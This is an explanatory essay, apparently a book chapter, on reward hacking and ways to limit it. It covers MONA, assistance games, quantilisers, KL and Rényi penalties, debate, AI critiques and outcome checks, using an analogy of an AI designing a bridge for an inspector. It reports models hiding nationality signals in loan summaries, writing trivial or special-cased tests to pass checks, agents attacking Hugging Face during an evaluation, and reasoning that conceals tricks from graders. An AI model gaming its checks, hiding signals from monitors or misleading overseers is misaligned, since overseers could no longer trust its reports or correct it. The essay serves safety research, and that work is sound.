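The model trained in the ordinary way hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and the model described her finances as healthy. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model wrote that she had very little to spare. Under MONA, the reward for the final decision did not affect how the model learned to write summaries, so training did not reward it for putting a signal in them.

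The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat a single easy test. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent tests.

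The overseer's approval must not depend on how things turn out. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals returned. In the town example, the inspector should approve a drilling plan because it seems likely to reveal the ground conditions. If he waited to see which plans led to approved designs and favoured those, the AI would again have a reason to choose boreholes that make the site look good.

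#### What step-by-step approval costs

MONA gives up good plans along with bad ones if the overseer cannot see their value. The researchers' example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. This is a real loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but in the loan task the higher score came from what the researchers wanted to prevent. However, the method does not limit an agent to copying people. The researchers prove that if the approval measures how well an expert could continue from each position, the agent scores at least as well as the expert.

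An AI could save some good plans by explaining unusual steps to the inspector. But each explanation is another chance to persuade him, and the researchers say that allowing explanations can make it easier to mislead the overseer within a single step. MONA does not prevent this single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

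The size of a step therefore matters. If producing the whole design counts as one step, approval in advance is the same as the original instruction. If the work consists of 3,000 small steps and the inspector spends five minutes on each, he needs 250 hours. The researchers recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately. Steps that look harmless one at a time could still add up to a bad plan, since MONA only removes the reward for planning them that way.

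A reader of the researchers' summary objected that the agent would learn to take actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. A reply gave the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then see that it hadn't helped and approve going back. This reply is convincing when mistakes show up quickly, but the inspector might not learn for years that he had approved the wrong borehole.

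The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They suggested it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the first part of that advice now looks weaker.

In these experiments the approval was often better than a real overseer could provide. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this approval with a learned imitation. Camera Dropbox is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. Heath trained simple models to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or the cheating,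 and used the difference between the two predictions as approval.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data the MONA researchers had released. Heath's own run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the new settings had a single run. The agent with learned approval rarely completed the task, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had not learned enough to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and says that longer training could either improve the agent or bring the cheating back. The result does not show whether MONA works with the imperfect approval that a town could supply.

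### "Build a sound bridge, and treat approval as evidence"

The wordings so far all make somebody's approval the target. The engineer could instead make a sound bridge the goal and tell the AI to learn from the inspector's verdict. She still can't write down everything a sound bridge needs, so the AI has to work some of it out.

*Assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, are a formal model of this arrangement. A person and an AI share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The AI starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these as it observes what the person says and does. Approval is then evidence of what the person wants and carries no reward of its own.

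How much an observation tells the AI depends on how it came about. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a design is sound after an approval are

odds before × (chance of approval if sound / chance of approval if unsound)

In an invented case, the AI starts out 50 per cent sure that its design is sound.

| How the approval came about | Chance of approval if sound | Chance of approval if unsound | Confidence after approval |
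|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector reads a complete file | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| The AI also sends a one-sided memo | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| The AI enters the approval itself | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Approval is weaker evidence of quality when the AI helped to produce it, and forged approval is no evidence at all. Suppose that a sound bridge is worth 1, an unsound one −4 and no bridge 0. If the town builds only when an honest inspection ends in approval, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 4, or 0.275. With the memo, the same policy has an expected value of −0.725, so the town would do better to build nothing. Because the memo makes the inspection worthless, an AI that values these outcomes as the town does has its own reason not to send it. It also has a reason to give the inspector the borehole data and to welcome a second opinion.

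*Inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies similar reasoning to the instruction itself. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so the AI treats it as evidence of what she wanted in those situations and stays uncertain about others. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot with only dirt and grass in mind, and the robot then encounters lava. Because she never considered lava, the reward function provides little evidence of what she would want there, and a cautious robot goes around it.

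The engineer wrote "get the inspector's approval" while thinking of ordinary designs. For those, approved designs and sound designs are nearly the same, so she would have written the instruction whichever of the two she wanted. The AI should therefore keep both possibilities open when it finds a design that would fool the inspector:

| Design | Value if she wants approval | Value if she wants a sound bridge |
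|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fools the inspector | 1 | −5 |

If p is the probability that she wants a sound bridge, the design that fools the inspector has an expected value of 1 − 6p. This is below the ordinary design's 0.9 whenever p is more than about 1.7 per cent, so even an AI that was 95 per cent sure she cared only about approval would choose the ordinary design.

#### When the AI's model is wrong

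These results depend on the numbers the AI starts with. Suppose it believes that its one-sided memos merely inform the inspector, and that he still passes only 10 per cent of unsound designs. After an approval, it will be 90 per cent confident that the design is sound when it should be 61 per cent confident, and it will see no harm in sending more memos. The town then gets much the same result as it would if the AI were trying to win approval.

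A wrong starting probability can do similar damage. If the AI begins 99.9 per cent sure that its design is sound, and the inspector rejects it after an honest review, the AI will still be about 98 per cent sure and will attribute the rejection to one of his occasional mistakes. In the instruction example, an AI that assigns zero probability to the possibility that the engineer wants a sound bridge will choose the design that fools the inspector.

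Small errors in the AI's model of the inspector may not matter. With the payoffs above, the town should build if the chance that the bridge is sound is above 80 per cent. The inspector's approval is enough to put the chance above that level if he passes fewer than about 24 per cent of unsound designs. If the AI believed that the figure was 10 per cent when it was really 20, the decision to build would still be right. But a wide search may pick out the unsound designs he is most likely to pass, and his error rate on those could be far above 24 per cent. To correct its model, the AI would need to find out which approved bridges had stood, and that can take decades.

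An AI could reduce some of its uncertainty by asking questions. Arbital describes a set of photographs in which the tanks appear on sunny days and the empty forests on cloudy ones. A system trained on them should notice that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fit and ask which one the user meant. The engineer could easily answer a similar question about bridges. Asking helps only if the AI has thought of the right possibilities and does not word the question to get the answer that makes its task easier.

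Yudkowsky objected that if a score is treated as an uncertain estimate, any error in defining what it estimates remains after the AI has learned everything else. One response is to keep the AI permanently uncertain. Arbital points out that if no evidence can reduce the AI's uncertainty, human behaviour can't either, so the AI has no reason to respond when someone shouts "stop". An AI that avoids anything that might be bad may never act. Its developers could be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that look safe, and the AI's search would find the mistakes in their definition of "looks safe".

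These are good reasons not to rely on uncertainty alone, but this wording is still stronger than a plain request for approval. An AI told to get approval gains by misleading the inspector even when it understands him perfectly, while an AI told to build a sound bridge gains by misleading him only when it has misunderstood him or the goal.

### The four wordings compared

| Wording | What it repairs | What it leaves open | What someone has to define |
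|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector approves, and you do not influence him | Bribes, lobbying and forged approvals, if the ban covers them | Designs he overrates unaided, and methods that nobody listed | Which influence is forbidden, or a full list of what is allowed |
| The inspector would approve if he were fully informed | Hidden flaws and lobbying of the real inspector | Designs that would fool the imagined inspector, and how to learn what the AI knows | The imagined inspector, and what counts as an honest report |
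| Take only steps that the inspector approves in advance | Rewards for schemes that need several steps | Misleading single steps, and good plans that he cannot appreciate | The size of a step, and a form of approval that ignores outcomes |
| Build a sound bridge, and treat approval as evidence | The reward for producing an approval | A wrong starting belief or a wrong model of the inspector | The possible goals, their probabilities, and how a verdict comes about |

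The town could combine some of these instructions by telling the AI to aim for a sound bridge, treat approval as evidence of soundness, and submit each step for approval in advance. The inspector could then refuse to let the AI send a memo that it wrongly believed was harmless. He would be less help with a problem that neither he nor the AI had recognised, such as silt that no borehole had reached.

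## Searching less and helping the judge see more

If the inspector's approval remains the target, the town can still make the AI search less hard for a high mark. It can also help the inspector notice more of a design's flaws.

### Choosing at random from the best designs

In the earlier example, the highest-marked of 10,000 drafts was worth −2.2 on average, because a search that wide usually found a trick design. Suppose the AI still writes 10,000 drafts but submits one of the 100 highest-marked at random. On average, one of those 100 is a trick design, so the town gets a trick design about 1 per cent of the time.

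An agent that chooses in this way is a *quantiliser*. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015. A quantiliser needs a score, a fraction q and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted process, such as ordinary engineering practice. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

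Its guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The options in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantiliser divides each one by q, and it gives every other option a probability of zero.
2. No option is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before.
3. The expected cost of a harm is the sum, over all options, of each option's probability times its cost. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the sum can't either.

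Let P(x) be the base probability of a design and Q(x) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Then for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

sum of Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × sum of P(x) × c(x)

The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to know what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, says the method limits expected harm to 10 times the base level for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It adds that no other method with the same bound does better. Because the harm might come from any single option, a method that guards against every possible harm can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The most it can do is raise the highest-scoring options to that limit.

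For the bridge example, with one trick design in 10,000 drafts, the results are:

| Fraction, q | Picks that are trick designs | Expected value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −5 |

Stopping the search early gives much the same protection. If the AI writes only 100 drafts and submits the best, no design can be more than 100 times as likely to be submitted as it was to appear in a single draft. The expected value is about 1.7, slightly less than a quantiliser achieves with q at 1 per cent.

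*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick from a large heap is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But the paper also raises the question of how to choose the acceptable level of risk. The table shows why this is hard. Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 per cent makes little difference to the average, but another tenfold reduction is disastrous. The town could predict this only if it knew how rare the trick designs were.

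### Where the guarantee fails

The bound multiplies the risk already in the base distribution. If one ordinary draft in 100 were a trick design, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent would pick only trick designs. A model trained on inspectors' approval is therefore a poor source of drafts, because the training may already have made such designs common.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, says the town has to assume that the trusted designs lose at most k points on average through things the score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If the omitted factors can only lower a design's value, a quantiliser's expected value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

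The condition that hidden effects can only lower a design's value is important. Suppose that of every 100 ordinary designs, 99 have a hidden benefit worth 1 point and one has a hidden cost of 99 points. The average hidden cost, k, is then zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the inspector gives the costly design his highest mark, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent always picks it and loses 99 points. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted designs has any guarantee.

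Repeated choices can also break the bound. Suppose the AI chooses the deck and the foundations separately, each with q at 10 per cent, and the bridge fails only with one combination of the two. Each half of that combination can become 10 times as likely, so the combination can become 100 times as likely. With ten parts, the factor could reach ten billion. Applying the method once to the whole design restores the bound, but the AI then has to draft and rank complete designs.

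The cap also limits good designs as much as bad ones. If a difficult valley needs a design that ordinary practice would produce once in 100,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent finds it at most once in 1,000. But the cap also guards against some dangerous shortcuts. An agent that only had to reach some minimum score could do so by building a second AI that maximises the score. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will rarely do this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely.

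Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a faulty score. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, and an agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The third task rewarded a car for being far to the right, so the car sat on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. To make a quantiliser, Carey took recorded human play, kept the attempts with the highest scores and trained a network to imitate them.

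The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser, with q at 1 per cent, also clearly beat a network that imitated all the human play at hopping. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous. The results suggest that a town with a good record of past bridges may do as well by copying past designs as by picking the better-marked ones.

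### The KL penalty and extreme errors

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with the standard RLHF penalty instead, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in a passage updated since its first appearance, describes this as the most popular such method in 2026. If P₀(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the trained model's, the penalty is

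β × sum of P(x) × log(P(x) / P₀(x))

A quantiliser limits the ratio of new to old probability for every answer. The KL penalty depends on the average of the ratio's logarithm, so a model can make a few answers enormously more likely and incur only a small penalty, provided that it still gives them rarely. Whether the gain in approval outweighs the penalty depends on how badly the judge can overrate an answer.

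A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that the judge overrates one of the starting model's answers by more than t points is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Suppose also that training makes the model give such an answer with probability 10/t. These answers then contribute at least 10 points to the average score, however large t is.

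| Error, t | How often the trained model exploits it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normally distributed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 5 million |

The penalty soon makes the strategy unworkable when errors are normally distributed, but with heavy-tailed errors, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score stays at 10. The model gives its ordinary answers nearly all the time, so the true value of what it writes hardly changes.

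Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed distributions in general. For any target score and any limit on the divergence, however small, some model exceeds the target while staying within the limit. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart when the optimisation achieves nothing, meaning that the true value ends up no better than the starting model's.

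The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They think training is more likely to find them when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. The model can then raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay under the cap by letting its other answers fall back towards their starting quality.

Selecting directly for high scores has the same problem. If the errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. Under the same conditions, a quantiliser with a very small q still caps harm, but the extra selection brings no benefit.

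With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, the conclusion reverses. If there is no upper limit on value, weakening the penalty can raise the expected true value as far as one likes. Independence is a strong assumption, since an inspector's errors probably depend on what kind of design he is looking at. A limit on each score would also prevent the catastrophic case, because an inspector who marks out of 100 can't overrate anything by a million points. (He can still pass a bridge that falls down.)

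To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models. One scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. They also searched for strings that this reward model would overrate. If a chat model used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time, it would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points. Extreme errors therefore do not seem to have been a problem for these reward models, though other judges may behave differently.

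### A stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which raises the probability ratios to a power before averaging them:

1/(α − 1) × log of the sum of P₀(x) × (P(x) / P₀(x))^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, until only the largest matters. A quantiliser limits that ratio, so the quantiliser and the KL penalty are at opposite ends of one scale. With α = 2, the three heavy-tailed cases in the table have divergences of 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so more extreme exploits now receive larger penalties.

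Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, limiting this divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. The 1/t³ example falls outside their class, but a penalty with α = 2 works there too because those errors have a finite variance. The theorem limits the inflation of the score but does not guarantee that the true value rises.

Their experiments add some evidence on that point. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model, not used in training, as a stand-in for true quality. Ordinary scores were not heavy-tailed, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers and exaggerates the extremes. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under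 Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the scores unaltered and trained a model to search for token sequences that a reward model overrates, including ones that make no sense as text. With the KL penalty, scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell, but with α at 2 or 4 they plateaued.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight throughout, while the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi penalty was therefore stricter, and some of its advantage may come from holding the model closer to its starting point. A heavier KL penalty might have prevented part of the collapse, though it could not offer the same guarantee.

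*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reaches a similar view in a different way. It penalises the chi-squared divergence in how often an agent visits each situation, rather than in its separate choices. This divergence and the Rényi divergence with α = 2 can each be calculated from the other. The paper proves that optimising with this penalty can improve the true reward under its definition of a correlated proxy. In its tests, the chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of weight.

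A developer could also build the caution into the judge. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and reports that a language model optimised against it no longer needs a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model optimised against an ordinary reward model moved far from its starting point and performed badly. An inspector could do the same by marking down any bridge unlike those he has assessed before, though he would then reject some good new ones.

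### Debate

The methods above all leave the inspector as easy to fool as before. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and each gains only if the judge decides in its favour. One AI would defend the bridge design, and the other would try to convince the inspector that the design is unsafe. If the file omits the west-bank boreholes, the second AI has a reason to point out the omission.

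Debate reduces how much the judge has to check. For example, an inspector can't read 400 pages of calculations in an afternoon, but an opponent can direct him to one disputed figure on page 340. The defender has to keep every part of its case consistent, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the inspector can confirm. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

Suppose the inspector alone passes 10 per cent of unsound designs. The opponent finds the flaw in 80 per cent of the designs he would have passed, and convinces him in 90 per cent of those cases. He now passes 10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8 per cent. This is a large improvement for a single design, but an AI can still keep submitting unsound designs until one passes. It now needs 82 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success, instead of 22, and may need fewer if it learns which flaws the opponent misses.

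The opponent also gains when it persuades the inspector to reject a sound bridge. If that happens often, honest designs earn fewer approvals and the AI has more to gain by influencing the inspector. It would help to give the opponent credit only for objections that later tests confirm, but those tests may take years.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt human judges, because participants found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones. The participants heard only one side, so the results don't show how well they would have judged a debate, where an opponent could challenge inaccurate claims but could also invent some of its own. The results do suggest keeping each turn short, since the AI's advantage seemed to come mostly from how much it wrote.

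Debate also can't reveal information that neither side has. Two copies of one model will tend to overlook the same things, and if both infer from rock on the east bank that the whole site is rock, neither will dispute it.

### AI-written critiques

A critique needs only one AI besides the author. The critic lists the problems it finds, and the judge decides which are real. This helps when the judge would recognise a flaw if it were pointed out but would not have looked for it. A critic rewarded for every complaint has a reason to invent some, while one rewarded for agreeing with the judge will tend to share the judge's blind spots.

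After the earlier loops failed, Wahi built a system that uses critiques to improve AI agents' instructions. One model, the Critic, reads the cases that an agent got wrong and diagnoses the cause. A second drafts a small change to the agent's instructions. A third, the Teacher, reviews the draft for faults, such as a rule that memorises one case. Only a separate program can test and apply changes, and it keeps a change only if the agent's pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

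If a mechanical check rejects a draft, the system doesn't let the Teacher overrule it. In the town's case, a program could reject any file without boreholes on both banks before the inspector or any AI critic read it. A persuasive argument can't change the result of such a check, but the check covers only what its author thought of.

Wahi also describes a way for the critiques to become a target. The model that drafts changes gets up to three attempts and remembers the Teacher's objections to its previous drafts, so it can learn to satisfy the Teacher without fixing the agent. Making the model forget the objections would prevent this, but would also make them much less useful.

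Better instructions for the judge did not solve the problem. In a separate test on ratings of software, Wahi rewrote a judge's marking criteria over six rounds, and its agreement with the reference ratings stopped improving. The only reliable gain came from changing the order in which the judge had to produce its output. The judges tended to give higher ratings to tidy code with descriptive comments and to miss defects that appeared only when the program ran. These findings depend partly on a model's ratings, because engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 projects and a model tuned to match them had rated the rest. Wahi did not compare the whole system with an otherwise identical one without a Critic, so the account shows how critiques can work and fail in practice, but not how much they help.

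### Checks against outcomes

Debate and critiques help the judge use evidence that somebody already has. Checking outcomes adds new evidence about the product itself, and the AI can't change the result by being persuasive. For example, the town could drill on the west bank, load a test pile, or build one span and measure how far it bends.

A judge often can't check everything when it has to decide. Quinn and colleagues note that with customer-service agents, the surest way to check a refund may be to issue it. They therefore used known outcomes to improve a judge that would later work without seeing the outcomes.

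The researchers collected 173 attempts at customer-service tasks, and a program labelled each one by comparing the final state of the database with the correct state. A language model read the judge's mistakes on some of these attempts and rewrote the judge's marking instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed best with the labels. They then stopped changing the instructions and tested the judge on tasks it had not seen. They did the same with 160 attempts at an online shopping task.

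On the examples used to choose between versions of the judge, agreement with the outcomes rose from 65.4 to 76.9 per cent for customer service and from 66.7 to 75.0 per cent for shopping. On new customer-service tasks, the fitted judge beat a judge with generic instructions by only the three cases mentioned earlier. On shopping, it ranked the attempts slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.37, but the generic judge's scores were slightly closer to the truth. Fitting a judge to outcomes brought a modest gain at best, and the gain looked larger on the examples used to choose the version.

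If the inspector also approves steps in advance, the town would have to keep its test results from him, since that approval must not depend on outcomes.

### Evidence outside the target

A check can remain informative if nobody rewards the AI for passing it. In the earlier example with 100 designs, the winner's expected mark was 3.55 and its expected value was 1.77. Suppose a second inspector, whose errors are just as large but independent, then marks the winner. His expected mark is 1.77, the same as the winner's expected value, because the search did not select for his errors.

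This works only to the extent that the two inspectors' errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second inspector's expected mark is about 2.66, halfway between the true value and the first mark. If the correlation is 1, the second inspector adds nothing. Language models trained on similar data may share many errors. For example, the invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. A second inspector with a drilling rig would be more useful than one who reads the same file as the first.

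*Spot checks* apply an expensive test to a random sample. If 1 per cent of 1,000 approved designs rest on undetected silt and the town drills at 50 of the sites, the town has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 10 per cent do, the chance is over 99 per cent. Spot checks therefore reveal common problems much more reliably than rare ones. The AI must not be able to tell which designs the town will check, or it can be careful with only those.

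Wahi's system includes cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The town could submit a file for a site where no safe bridge is possible and see whether the AI still produces an approved design.

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can also serve as evidence. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was not to show it to graders. If graders could mark the reasoning down for mentioning a trick, training would favour models that don't mention the trick, whether or not they still use it. Ungraded reasoning is more likely to reveal a plan to mislead the grader. It can still be incomplete or inaccurate, and training on the final answers may change it indirectly.

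Developers can turn a check into a target without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions and release the one that scores best on a held-out test. If the test's errors are normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average. If all 20 versions are unsafe and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a safety check, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent.

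Twenty choices apply far less selection pressure than the thousands of comparisons in a training run, so a held-out check usually loses its value more slowly. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate improves on training cases but not on held-out cases. The warning is useful, but if developers keep making changes until it stops, they are selecting on the held-out cases as well. They can slow the check's loss of value by regularly replacing the held-out cases and reserving one set for a single final test, whose result they accept even if it is bad.

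A test of the true value itself would not have this problem, since it would have no errors to exploit. Selecting versions by their chains of thought is especially prone to it. If developers discard every version whose reasoning mentions fooling the inspector, they may keep one that fools him without mentioning it.
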